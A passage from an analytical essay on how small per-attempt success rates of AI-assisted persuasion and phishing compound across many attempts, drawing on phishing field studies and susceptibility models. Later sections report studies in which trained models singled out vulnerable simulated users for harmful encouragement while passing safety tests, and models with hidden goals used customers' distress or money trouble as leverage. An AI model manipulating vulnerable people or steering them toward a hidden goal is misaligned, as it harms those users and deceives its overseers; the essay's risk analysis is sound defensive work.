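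Subgroup analyses can also miss susceptible people because researchers divide participants by lasting characteristics, such as age. An employee may comply with a request because she is tired, has just started the job or believes it comes from her manager. A comparison of age groups doesn't capture any of these circumstances, and some of them may change within a week.

None of this is evidence that a susceptible minority exists. Coppock's results are a good reason to expect an AI's average effect to be similar across groups, but they provide little evidence about the most susceptible person in a thousand.

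### From opinion to act

Even if researchers could measure how far each person's opinion moved, they would still need to know who would act on the change. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the AIs that are best at changing opinions are also best at changing behaviour. Participants counted as having signed a petition only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

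The first experiment compared 15 versions of the persuader, combining five AI models with three kinds of instruction. Versions that did more to increase support for a petition were no better at getting people to sign it, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. A second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies and found a correlation of 0.18, which was also too small to distinguish from zero.

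The clearest example is an instruction to provide facts about the issue. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition nearly three times as much as other instructions did (0.20 versus 0.07 standard deviations), but it didn't raise signing any more than they did (about 12 versus 13 percentage points). In the second experiment, providing facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

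With only 15 versions to compare, a true correlation of around 0.5 could easily produce a result near zero, and the estimate from eight strategies is even less precise. The correlations also compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so a person whose opinion rises could still be more likely to sign. Even so, they show that ranking AIs by their effect on opinion is a poor way to find out which will get the most people to act.

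One possible reason is that the people whose opinions the AI changed were not the people it got to sign. In an exploratory analysis, it affected opinion mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and signing mainly among those who did. The supporters already agreed with the cause and needed only a push to act. Similarly, an AI could push an employee who has always thought a security rule was pointless into breaking it without changing his mind, so his opinion score wouldn't change.

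All these acts took little effort, and the AI seems to have had less influence when acting took more. In the first experiment, participants could click a button up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition. Talking to the AI added an average of 2.3 clicks, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. Clicks and signatures are too different to compare precisely, though, and neither put anyone's job at risk. The researchers say it remains to be tested whether their results extend to higher-stakes behaviour. The head of security therefore has no measured relationship for converting a change of opinion into the likelihood of a risky or forbidden act.

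### Why the average does not determine p

She would also need to know how much employees differ in their willingness to release the secret. Suppose each employee has a score for that willingness and releases the secret if the score reaches 90. The scores follow a bell curve with an average of 20, and persuasion raises everyone's score by the same amount. The table shows how often a request would succeed for two standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores are spread.

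| Standard deviation | Plain request | Everyone's score rises by 2 | Everyone's score rises by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 in 650,000 | 1 in 340,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 740 |

With the narrower spread, a 10-point rise makes success about 20 times as likely, but the request still fails almost every time because nearly everyone started so far below 90 that the rise leaves them short of it. With the wider spread, a rise of only two points gives a success rate more than ten times as high as the 10-point rise did with the narrower spread. Those successes all count as compromises, although most would also have happened after a plain request.

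Real scores are unlikely to follow a bell curve so far from the average, and nobody has measured them for releasing secrets. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, but the sensitivity to the spread is realistic. A persuasion evaluation estimates how far the average moves, but the success rate in this model depends mainly on how many employees were close to 90 before the attacker contacted them.

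## How small success rates add up over many attempts

The company in the first section faced 50,000 attempts a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success, which gave it a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one compromise. That figure assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts are independent. Neither assumption is realistic if an attacker keeps contacting the same 1,000 employees and some are much easier to fool than others. The true figure could then be far lower, and in other circumstances it could be somewhat higher.

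### The compounding formula

An attempt that succeeds with probability p fails with probability 1 − p. Two independent attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one succeeds, which gives the formula from the first section:

campaign success probability = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

When p is small, 1 − p is almost the same as e^(−p), where e is about 2.718. This gives a simpler version:

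campaign success probability ≈ 1 − e^(−Np).

The approximation is good even when p is as large as one in 100. For 100 attempts at that rate, the exact chance of at least one success is 63.4 per cent, and the approximation gives 63.2 per cent. It depends only on the product Np, the expected number of successes. Blocking nine attempts in ten before they reach anybody therefore helps as much as making every attempt ten times less likely to succeed.

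| p | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 | N = 1 million | N = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63.4% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | >99.9% |
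| 1 in 10 million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A million attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, give a 63 per cent chance of at least one compromise, and it takes about three million attempts to reach 95 per cent. While the expected number of compromises, Np, is below about 0.1, the chance of at least one is almost equal to Np, so it grows nearly in proportion to the number of attempts. Once Np passes about five, at least one compromise is almost certain, and further attempts mostly add more compromises.

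### How small p has to be

The head of security may want to work backwards, from a risk she can accept to the p she would need. If the chance of any compromise must stay below δ, solving the formula for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N) ≈ δ/N.

The chance of at least one compromise over 50,000 attempts stays below 1 per cent only if each attempt's chance of success is below about one in five million. That is 500 times lower than the one in 10,000 in the example. If AI lets attackers make ten times as many attempts, the chance of success per attempt must be another ten times lower.

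The shortcut δ/N is slightly stricter than necessary, and the difference grows with δ. *Time to Pregnancy* (Sozou and Hartshorne, 2012) uses the exact version to study how long couples take to conceive. A couple with a 50 per cent chance of conceiving within 12 menstrual cycles has a 5.6 per cent chance in each cycle, whereas δ/N gives 4.2 per cent. When δ is below 10 per cent, the two answers differ by about a twentieth at most.

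### One attempt on many people, or many attempts on the same people

Some people are easier to persuade than others, so an attempt's chance of success, θ (theta), varies from person to person, and p is the average of θ across people. Whether these differences matter depends on how the attacker spreads the attempts.

Suppose a persuader makes one attempt on each of N people, picked at random from a large population. Each attempt involves a fresh pick and has the same chance p of success, however θ varies between people, so the formula is exact. The risk is the same whether everyone has a one in 10,000 chance of giving way or one person in 10,000 always gives way and the rest never do.

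Repeated attempts on the same people work differently, because the result depends on how susceptibility varies between them as well as on the average. If everyone in a group has a 10 per cent chance of giving way each time, 65 per cent will have given way at least once after ten attempts on each person, and almost all of them will have after 50. If half the group have a 20 per cent chance and the other half have none, the average is still 10 per cent, but only 45 per cent will have given way after ten attempts, and the share can never exceed half. The susceptible people give way early, and later attempts on them add nobody new.

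This holds for any spread of θ. Someone with rate θ holds out through n attempts with probability (1 − θ)^n, and the average of this probability across people is never smaller than (1 − p)^n. This is because the graph of (1 − θ)^n against θ curves upwards, so averaging over high and low values of θ gives at least the value at the average rate p (Jensen's inequality).

Sozou and Hartshorne show how large the effect can be in one of their model populations, where 5 per cent of couples cannot conceive and the rest vary in fertility. The average chance of conceiving in the first cycle is 36.4 per cent. Among couples still trying after 12 cycles, the chance in the next cycle is 6.0 per cent. The chance falls because the more fertile couples conceive and leave the group, not because any couple becomes less fertile. After 12 cycles, 90.6 per cent of couples have conceived, compared with 99.6 per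 cent if every couple had a 36.4 per cent chance in each cycle. The total levels off at about 94 per cent.

Differences in susceptibility between employees must be extreme to offer much protection to a company that wants no compromises at all. In each row of the next table, the average p is one in 10,000 and each of 1,000 employees faces 50 attempts. The employees are a random sample from a large population, and susceptibility in that population is more concentrated in each successive row.

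| Who gives way | Employees compromised, on average | Chance of at least one compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, to 1 attempt in 10,000 | 5.0 | 99.3% |
| 1 person in 100, to 1 attempt in 100 | 3.9 | 98.1% |
| 1 person in 1,000, to 1 attempt in 10 | 1.0 | 63.0% |
| 1 person in 10,000, to every attempt | 0.1 | 9.5% |

In every row, five attempts succeed on average. In the second row, the successes are still mostly spread over different people, because 50 attempts that each have a 1 in 100 chance seldom succeed twice with the same employee, so the risk hardly changes. In the last row, nine companies in ten employ nobody who would ever give way, and the tenth employs someone who gives way 50 times.

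### A model of how people differ

Calculating the effect for real people requires a description of how θ varies from person to person. A common choice is the Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its average is α/(α + β). For a given average, smaller values of α and β mean people differ more.

Combining this distribution with repeated attempts gives the Beta-binomial model. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply it to attackers who send a language model the same harmful request over and over. Their success rates say nothing about people, but the mathematics is the same. The probability that a randomly chosen person holds out through n attempts is

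P(no success in n attempts) = [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + n)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + n)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole.

Under the same model, if a person has resisted j attempts, the chance that the next one succeeds is α/(α + β + j). This chance starts at the average and shrinks with every failure, since each failure is evidence that the person is hard to persuade.

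For large n, the formula is close to

P(no success in n attempts) ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × n^(−α).

This is a power law, which falls much more slowly than the exponential (1 − p)^n. Suppose 1 per cent of people have resisted every attempt so far. If they all had the same θ, doubling the number of attempts would leave 0.01 per cent. Under a power law with α = 0.9, doubling would leave about 0.54 per cent.

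The average chance of holding out declines slowly even though each individual's chance falls exponentially. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, a person has a 35 per cent chance of holding out through ten attempts and a 0.003 per cent chance of holding out through 100. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain this pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* for language models that make repeated attempts at a set of problems. After n attempts, the remaining cases are mostly those with success rates of around 1/n or less, so the average depends on how many such cases there are.

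They prove that if the density of success rates θ near zero is proportional to θ^(b − 1), the average failure rate after n attempts eventually falls in proportion to n^(−b). The converse also holds under mild technical conditions, so a power law is evidence that the density has that shape near zero. A Beta distribution has this shape, with b equal to α. If everybody's success rate were at least 1 per cent, the decline would eventually be exponential. If some people's success rate were exactly zero, the average failure rate would level off above zero, as it does among couples because some cannot conceive.

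The power law therefore describes the most resistant people, whose resistance determines how long an attacker would need to compromise everybody. An attacker who needs to compromise only one person will usually succeed long before that resistance makes a difference.

### Eight phishing emails to 14,733 employees

Phishing emails imitate a trusted sender to get people to click a link, open a file or type in a password. Many organisations send harmless test versions to their own staff, so phishing is one of the few kinds of deception with large records of repeated attempts on the same people. In the two experiments below, an attempt is one email to one employee. People designed the emails, so the click rates don't measure AI persuasion.

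Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT. The company chose 14,733 of them at random and sent each one eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months, in random order and at random times. The emails imitated broad campaigns, such as parcel delivery notices or requests to check a password, and used no personal details. Employees knew that the company sometimes ran such exercises, but not that a study was under way.

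Employees clicked on 6,680 of the 117,864 emails, or 5.67 per cent. If each email had independently had that chance of success, 37.3 per cent of employees would have clicked at least once. In fact 32.1 per cent did, about 770 fewer people than predicted. More employees clicked repeatedly than predicted (9.8 per cent clicked at least twice, compared with 7.2 per cent), so clicks were more concentrated than they would have been by chance.

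Not every click leads to a compromise. The company also recorded "dangerous actions", in which employees went on to submit a password or enable the hidden programs in an attached file. Employees took a dangerous action after 4.14 per cent of emails, and 25.4 per cent of employees took at least one, compared with the 28.7 per cent expected if the outcome of each email were independent. These figures may still overstate the number of compromises, because the company did not check whether the passwords were real.

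A Beta distribution with α of about 0.9 and β of about 15.1 matches both the click rate and the share of employees who ever clicked. Under this model, 9.7 per cent of employees would click at least twice, which is close to the true figure, which was not used in the fit. An employee has a nearly 6 per cent chance of clicking on the first email, but one who has ignored 99 emails has only about a 0.8 per cent chance of clicking on the next.

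Extending the model to 100 emails per person gives about 84 per cent of employees clicking at least once, compared with 99.7 per cent under independence. To reach 95 per cent, the company would have to send each person roughly 400 emails instead of 52. (The power-law shortcut works badly here because β is large compared with eight emails, and it would even give a negative share of people clicking. Feng and colleagues provide a correction for such cases, which replaces n with n + β + (α − 1)/2 in the shortcut.)

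The 84 per cent is only an illustration, because other models match the same data but predict different totals over many emails. Suppose that 56 per cent of employees click on one email in ten and the other 44 per cent never click. This reproduces both the 5.67 per cent click rate and the 32.1 per cent who ever clicked, but the share who had ever clicked would level off at 56 per cent by 100 emails. The Beta model fits better, because this one predicts slightly too many repeat clickers (10.7 per cent). But eight emails are too few to show whether someone who ignored them all would click on the fiftieth or never click. Feng and colleagues also caution that fitted values of α and β describe the data they came from and are not universal constants.

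The study's design also created some of the spread between employees. A third of them saw no warnings on the emails, a third saw a short warning and a third saw a detailed one. These groups clicked 3,964, 1,427 and 1,289 times respectively. Applying the independence formula to each group separately and averaging the results gives 35.4 per cent instead of 37.3. The warnings therefore account for roughly a third of the gap between the formula's original 37.3 per cent and the 32.1 per cent of employees who clicked.

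Training also increased clicks. Half the employees saw an educational page if they fell for an email, and this half clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the other half. Repeat clicks raise the average click rate, and therefore the formula's prediction, without adding to the number of people who ever clicked. In the half without training, the click rate was about 5.2 per cent, which would give a prediction of 35 per cent. Some of the apparent difference between employees may therefore come from a change in their behaviour after their first mistake.

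The chance of at least one click also depends on how the attempts are spread across employees. One email to each of 100 random employees would produce at least one click 99.7 per cent of the time if the employees respond independently, whereas 100 emails to one random employee would do so only about 84 per cent of the time under the Beta model. A company's more careful employees therefore do little to protect it from an attacker who can reach everyone.

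### A hospital trial with more tempting emails

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed a similar experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. It covered 19,789 employees and eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing emails between January and October 2023. Employees failed if they clicked the link in an email. The hospital randomly assigned four fifths of them to receive some form of training after failing, and the rest to see only an error page.

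About 10 per cent of employees clicked in a typical round, but 56 per cent clicked at least once over eight months. Hundreds clicked on the eighth email after avoiding the first seven.

The experiment used ten different emails, and click rates varied widely among them. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8 per cent clicked on one about changes to the vacation policy. Training, by comparison, lowered the failure rate by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. If an attacker sent the same message to ten random employees, the password message would get at least one click about 17 per cent of the time and the vacation message 97 per cent of the time. A p measured with one message may therefore be wrong by a factor of 17 for another, even within the same workforce.

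The simple formula matches the trial's result only by coincidence. In the first month 9.7 per cent of employees clicked, and compounding that rate over eight months gives 55.8 per cent, almost exactly the true total. But several of the later emails were much more tempting, so the average failure rate over the whole trial was 12.7 per cent. At that rate, with each employee receiving about 7.5 emails on average, independence would predict about 64 per cent. Differences between employees kept the total below that, offsetting the effect of the more tempting emails.

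The number of repeat clickers shows that some employees were more likely to click than others. Even if every employee had received all eight emails, with a 12.7 per cent chance of clicking on each, only about 1.2 per cent would have clicked four times or more. In the trial 3.5 per cent did, and one person failed every round.

Sending everyone eight emails of varying strength leads slightly more people to click at least once than sending eight of average strength. Someone who receives one email with a 30 per cent success rate and one with a 2 per cent rate has a 31.4 per cent chance of clicking at least once, compared with 29.4 per cent for two emails at 16 per cent each. In the hospital trial, allowing for this raises the formula's prediction from 64 per cent to about 65, slightly further from the observed 56 per cent.

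Neither experiment measures the chance that no one in an organisation clicks, which was effectively zero from the first round. In a real attack, the filters that these organisations switched off for the tests would block some of the emails, and staff who reported an email could help to stop the rest.

### When nobody knows p

So far p has been a known number. In practice the head of security has to estimate it, and any error in her estimate applies to every attempt. If an AI is better at impersonating her colleagues than she thought, her estimate will be too low for all 50,000 attempts.

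Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that p is one in 1,000 and a 90 per cent chance that the attack never works. The average value of p is still one in 10,000, and the expected number of successes is still five. But the chance of at least one compromise falls from 99.3 per cent to 10 per cent, because compromises happen only if the attack works, in which case she can expect about 50.

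| Belief about p | Expected successes in 50,000 attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| Equally likely to be 1 or 19 in 100,000 | 5 | 69.7% |
| 10% chance of 1 in 1,000, otherwise zero | 5 | 10.0% |

In general, the expected number of successes equals N times the average of p, but the chance of at least one success is lower than 1 − (1 − p)^N gives when p is set to that average. The same mathematics applies when people differ. Sozou and Hartshorne point out that one probability distribution can describe either a varied population or uncertainty about a single couple, and the Beta-binomial formula works for both. When the distribution describes shared uncertainty, n must be the total number of attempts in the campaign, not the number per person.

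For example, a Beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 9,999 also has an average of one in 10,000. When α is 1, the chance of no compromise in N attempts is β/(β + N). For 50,000 attempts, this is about 17 per cent, so the chance of at least one compromise is about 83 per cent.

A lower chance of any compromise can come with a higher chance of many. A company that would go bankrupt after 20 compromises is safer with a steady five a year than with a one in ten chance of 50. Uncertainty about p also makes early results informative. If the first 10,000 attempts all fail, the attack is more likely not to work at all, while a single success would prove that it does.

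Uncertainty can also make the risk higher than a best guess suggests. The rule compares the true figure with the *average* of p, and a best guess can be far below the average. Suppose the head of security is 95 per cent sure that p is one in ten million but allows a 5 per cent chance that it is one in 10,000. Putting the more likely value into the formula gives a 0.5 per cent chance of a compromise over 50,000 attempts. Taking both possibilities into account gives 5.4 per cent, and more than nine tenths of that comes from the possibility she thought unlikely. Most of her risk may therefore lie in a part of the range that is hard to test.

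### Which kinds of dependence raise the risk

The next table compares several situations with the simple formula. Each comparison uses the same average success rate over the whole campaign, so only the pattern of successes differs.

| Situation | Chance of at least one compromise | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts on the same people, who differ | Lower | Several successes fall on the same person |
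| All attempts rely on one story, which may or may not work | Lower | The attempts tend to succeed or fail together |
| One attempt on every member of a fixed group, who differ | Higher | The attacker is sure to reach the most susceptible member |
| Every target receives a set mixture of weak and strong stories | Higher | Each target is sure to face a strong one |
| Attempts exploit different weaknesses | Higher | One attempt tends to work where another fails |

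The formula can understate the risk when an attacker contacts everyone in a fixed group. If one of the company's 1,000 employees always gives way and the others never do, the average success rate is one in 1,000. An attacker who contacts every employee once is certain to succeed, but the formula gives a 63 per cent chance of a compromise after 1,000 attempts. That figure would be right for 1,000 people picked at random from a large population with the same average, because the sample might not include anyone who gives way.

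The success rate p can also change during a campaign. An attacker who learns from failed attempts, or builds trust over several conversations, raises the success rate of later attempts, so a p measured on first contact will be too low for the whole campaign. If employees warn each other, later attempts succeed less often and the measured p will be too high.

When the average is correct, dependence between attempts can greatly lower the chance that a campaign succeeds at least once, but can raise it only to a known limit. The chance is lowest when all attempts succeed or fail together, because it is then p however many attempts there are. If no two attempts succeed in the same campaign, the chance reaches its upper limit of Np, or 100 per cent if Np is 1 or more. Every other pattern falls between these limits.

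The upper limit Np is useful when the risk is small. If Np is 0.01, the formula for independent attempts gives a 0.995 per cent chance of at least one compromise, and no form of dependence can raise that chance above 1 per cent. Keeping p below δ/N therefore keeps the chance of any compromise below δ, whether or not the attempts are independent. This holds only if p is the true average over every attempt in the campaign, including attempts on the most susceptible employees and attempts the attacker makes after months of practice.

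## Attackers who choose their targets and change their methods

Researchers usually measure success on a random sample of volunteers, with one fixed set of instructions for the AI. An attacker can pick people who are easier to persuade and keep changing the message until it works better. Either makes the attacker's success rate higher than the measured rate, and picking the right people can make it hundreds of times higher.

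### What choosing targets does to the success rate

Suppose one person in 1,000 would comply with one attempt in five, and nobody else would ever comply. An attacker would need on average 5,000 attempts per success if he contacted people at random, but only five if he could recognise the susceptible people and contacted only them.

A more realistic attacker uses an imperfect screen to guess who is susceptible. Suppose the screen correctly flags 80 per cent of susceptible people and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. In a population of a million, it flags 800 of the 1,000 susceptible people and 9,990 of the rest. Only 7.4 per cent of the flagged people are susceptible, but targeting this group still reduces the number of attempts per success to about 67.

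In general, if a share s of people are susceptible and comply with probability θ, and the screen catches a share c of them and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

attempts per success = (1/θ) × [1 + f(1 − s)/(cs)].

| Susceptible people caught | Others wrongly flagged | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| No screen | No screen | 5,000 |
| 50% | 10% | 1,004 |
| 80% | 5% | 317 |
| 80% | 1% | 67 |
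| 100% | 1% | 55 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 11 |
| 100% | 0% | 5 |

Even the poor screen in the second row makes the attacker five times as efficient. Once a screen catches most susceptible people, the attacker gains more by reducing false positives than by finding the few it missed, because almost everyone is in the group that never complies.

An attacker using the 80 per cent, 1 per cent screen would have a success rate per attempt 74 times the average rate that a test on random people is meant to estimate.

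Selecting targets lets an attacker get nearly the same result as contacting everybody, with far fewer attempts. It cannot produce more compromises than contacting everybody would, because it doesn't make anyone easier to persuade. If the head of security's 1,000 employees were a random sample of this population, sending each of them one message would have an 18 per cent chance of causing at least one compromise. With the screen, the attacker would send about 11 messages and have a 15 per cent chance, whereas 11 messages to random employees would give him a 0.2 per cent chance. If he tried each flagged person ten times, and a susceptible person's chance of complying stayed at one in five, about 108 attempts would give him a 51 per cent chance. Trying all 1,000 employees ten times each would raise that only to 59 per cent.

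The head of security can calculate a worst case without knowing how well the attacker screens employees. If attempts on her 1,000 employees have an average success rate of one in 10,000, the individual rates add up to 0.1, so the ten most susceptible employees can average at most one in 100. Ten attempts on random employees would carry about a 0.1 per cent risk of a compromise, but one attempt on each of those ten could carry a risk of nearly 10 per cent. In that case, a limit on attempts protects her much less than the average suggests.

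There is little evidence on how well real screens work. In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, the AI's advantage varied only modestly between demographic and psychological groups, so a screen based on these traits would probably be weak. A screen based on what people reveal about themselves while talking to an AI may be more useful.

### Models that find the vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that a model can learn to select people without being told to, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to earn thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by another model. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded good advice, but some, whom the researchers call "gameable", rewarded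 encouragement to act on the urge.

Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage the harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by details in their backgrounds. In the main experiment these details implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the details did not suggest gullibility.

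The researchers then ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored the same as before training. A random sample of 50 users would contain no gameable ones 36 per cent of the time, and a larger sample would solve that problem. But even a benchmark with many questions can miss the behaviour if none of them resembles a message from a vulnerable user.

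Two remedies only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to stop the harmful advice, even when it made up three quarters of the data, although it improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. When the chatbot booked travel, filtering stopped it from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking instead.

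All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers chose what those users would reward. The experiment therefore shows that training on feedback can teach a model to single out a small minority, but it doesn't show how many real people are in that minority or how often they would do what the model encouraged.

Later work found similar targeting in models that nobody had trained for it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 invented situations. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then secretly instructed it to steer the customer to the other. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model at first recommended the refund all 20 times. After the secret instruction, it used the customer's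 lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do so. The researchers compared customers who disclosed a problem with otherwise identical customers who said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. Across the nine open models, the hidden goal made models use the customer's situation as leverage more often, and this increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for the comparison customers, and 6.7 points larger for distressed customers. Having nobody to talk to made no difference, and customers who said they understood little faced slightly less of this pressure than those who said they knew a lot.

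Some models did not behave this way. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in about 2 per cent of replies or fewer, whatever the instructions. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31 per cent of replies, but less often when users had money trouble than when they did not. The newest Gemini model in the test pushed it more often when users were in distress or had money trouble, by 19.4 and 21.6 percentage points respectively.

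These figures describe what the models wrote, and no real customer had to decide whether to comply. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues that tested people's choices, using GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective. The odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. If 20 per cent would have chosen the worse option without the advisers' influence, a fivefold rise in the odds would raise that share to 56 per cent.

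### Improving the message

In their 2025 experiments on political opinion, Hackenburg and colleagues compared several ways of making an AI more persuasive. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and an instruction to rely on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Some strategies based on psychological theory did worse than the plain instruction. An evaluation that uses one poorly chosen instruction will therefore underestimate how persuasive the model can be.

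Some training methods also helped. Models trained to imitate 9,000 successful conversations showed no detectable improvement, but using a second model to choose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive, from at least 12 candidates, added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3 for open models. The gain for commercial models was only about 0.6 points. This method also made a small version of Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards on the largest commercial models protect less if an attacker can get similar results from a small model they control.

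When the researchers combined the best model, instructions, training and personal information, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they tested. Among people who initially disagreed, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2.

The effect on rare acts could be proportionally larger. In the earlier model, an employee releases a secret once her willingness reaches 90. Raising willingness by 15.9 points instead of 9.4 makes success about three times as likely with the wider spread of scores and six times as likely with the narrower one. This assumes that persuasion shifts willingness to break a rule as much as it shifts political opinion, which nobody has shown.

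An attacker can also test several messages and keep the best. In the hospital phishing trial, recipients clicked on the average email about 13 per cent of the time and on the most tempting one 31 per cent of the time. A few hundred test emails would be enough to detect a difference that large. Messages that rarely succeed are much harder to compare. An attacker would need well over 100,000 attempts with each to tell one that works once in 10,000 attempts from one that works twice as often.

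He would therefore have to learn from something more common, such as clicks or replies, which may not predict compromises. In the petition experiments, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were no better at getting signatures. An attacker who optimised for clicks or replies could similarly get more of them without raising p.

### Does personalisation help?

Results on personalisation are mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 was more persuasive in debates when it had personal information about its opponent, and another in which personalised messages did better than generic ones. They also cite one that found little benefit from tailoring political messages, which is consistent with the gain of less than half a point in the 2025 experiments.

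Personal details in phishing make a false message look like part of the recipient's normal work, whether or not the recipient is unusual. Even if such details make political arguments only slightly more persuasive, that result is a poor guide to their effect in phishing.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to its target, on 101 people, mostly students and others connected with universities. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups and counted how many clicked a link. An adapted spam email got clicks from 12 per cent of its group, while an email by human experts and emails that an AI researched and wrote by itself each got 54 per cent. When a person could correct the AI's work, 56 per cent clicked.

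Each group had only about 25 people, so a result of 54 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 70 per cent, and the equal scores don't show that the AI matched the experts. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI tailored each of its emails. Participants had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails", which may have made them more willing to click than people who weren't expecting such emails.

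A much larger field experiment found lower rates. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 people as part of a university's awareness training. Generic emails got clicks from 3.9 per cent of recipients, and AI-personalised emails got clicks from 10.0 per cent, about two and a half times the rate. Generic emails had similar click rates whether a person or an AI wrote them.

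Emails that people had personalised by hand had the highest success rate, at 24.2 per cent. According to Phishing Tackle, a phishing-awareness company, only 100 people received these, which would put the true rate between about 17 and 34 per cent, still clearly above the AI's rate. Czybik and colleagues deliberately modelled an attacker with modest means, who used freely available models on his own computers and made no special effort to improve the emails, so the result does not settle whether AI in general is worse than people at writing phishing emails. They describe their figure as a conservative lower bound.

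More information about a person did not always help, and recipients with a low to medium amount of public information were the most likely to click. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In the study, 180 American workers saw emails that GPT-4o had written with increasing amounts of detail about their jobs. The share who said they would click rose from 31.9 per cent when GPT-4o was given only their workplace to 43.0 per cent when it was also given their name, their duties, a colleague and a shared project. But a third of participants' comments about personal details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague, and an AI that adds more details has more chances to make such mistakes.

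These workers knew that every email was fake, so the percentages don't estimate real clicks. The comparison between levels of personalisation is more useful. As emails became more personal, the share of responses in which workers said they would report the email fell from about 25 to 16 per cent. If people behave this way in practice, personalisation would bring the attacker more clicks and give the company fewer warnings. Francia and colleagues also found no reliable difference by age, gender, confidence or experience of phishing, which is further evidence that an attacker could not use such facts to screen targets well.

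All these experiments stop at the click or before it, so their rates are higher than the rates of compromise would be.

### Why attackers pass up many possible attacks

Most people lose nothing to fraud in a typical year, even if a few in every thousand will fall for almost anything. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, gives an economic explanation. An attacker has to decide whom to pursue before he knows who will pay, and he spends time on every false lead. When good targets are rare, that time can be worth more than the successes bring in, so he leaves the whole group alone, including the people he could have defrauded. An implausible opening story can even make a scam more profitable, because sceptical people drop out before the scammer has spent any time on them.

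In the screening example, suppose each conversation takes $20 of somebody's time. With the 80 per cent, 1 per cent screen, a success costs about $1,350 in conversations when one person in 1,000 is susceptible. If only one in 100,000 were susceptible, each success would take more than 6,000 conversations and cost about $125,000. A $5,000 prize would therefore make the attack worthwhile in the first population but not in the second, even though both contain people who would comply.

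Research on phishing suggests the same thing. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the 101-person study, cites a 2016 simulation by Konradt and colleagues. The simulation suggested that phishing is so unprofitable that only people who strongly like taking risks would do it.

Automated conversation weakens this protection by making false leads cheap to pursue. The next table assumes that one person in 1,000 is susceptible and that looking somebody up costs three cents, about what Czybik and colleagues paid for each personalised email. For each success, an attacker who uses the screen has to look up 6,250 people and talk to 67 of them. The conversation costs are illustrative.

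| Cost of one conversation | Cost per success, contacting people at random | Cost per success, with the screen |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $100,000 | $1,536 |
| $1 | $5,000 | $255 |
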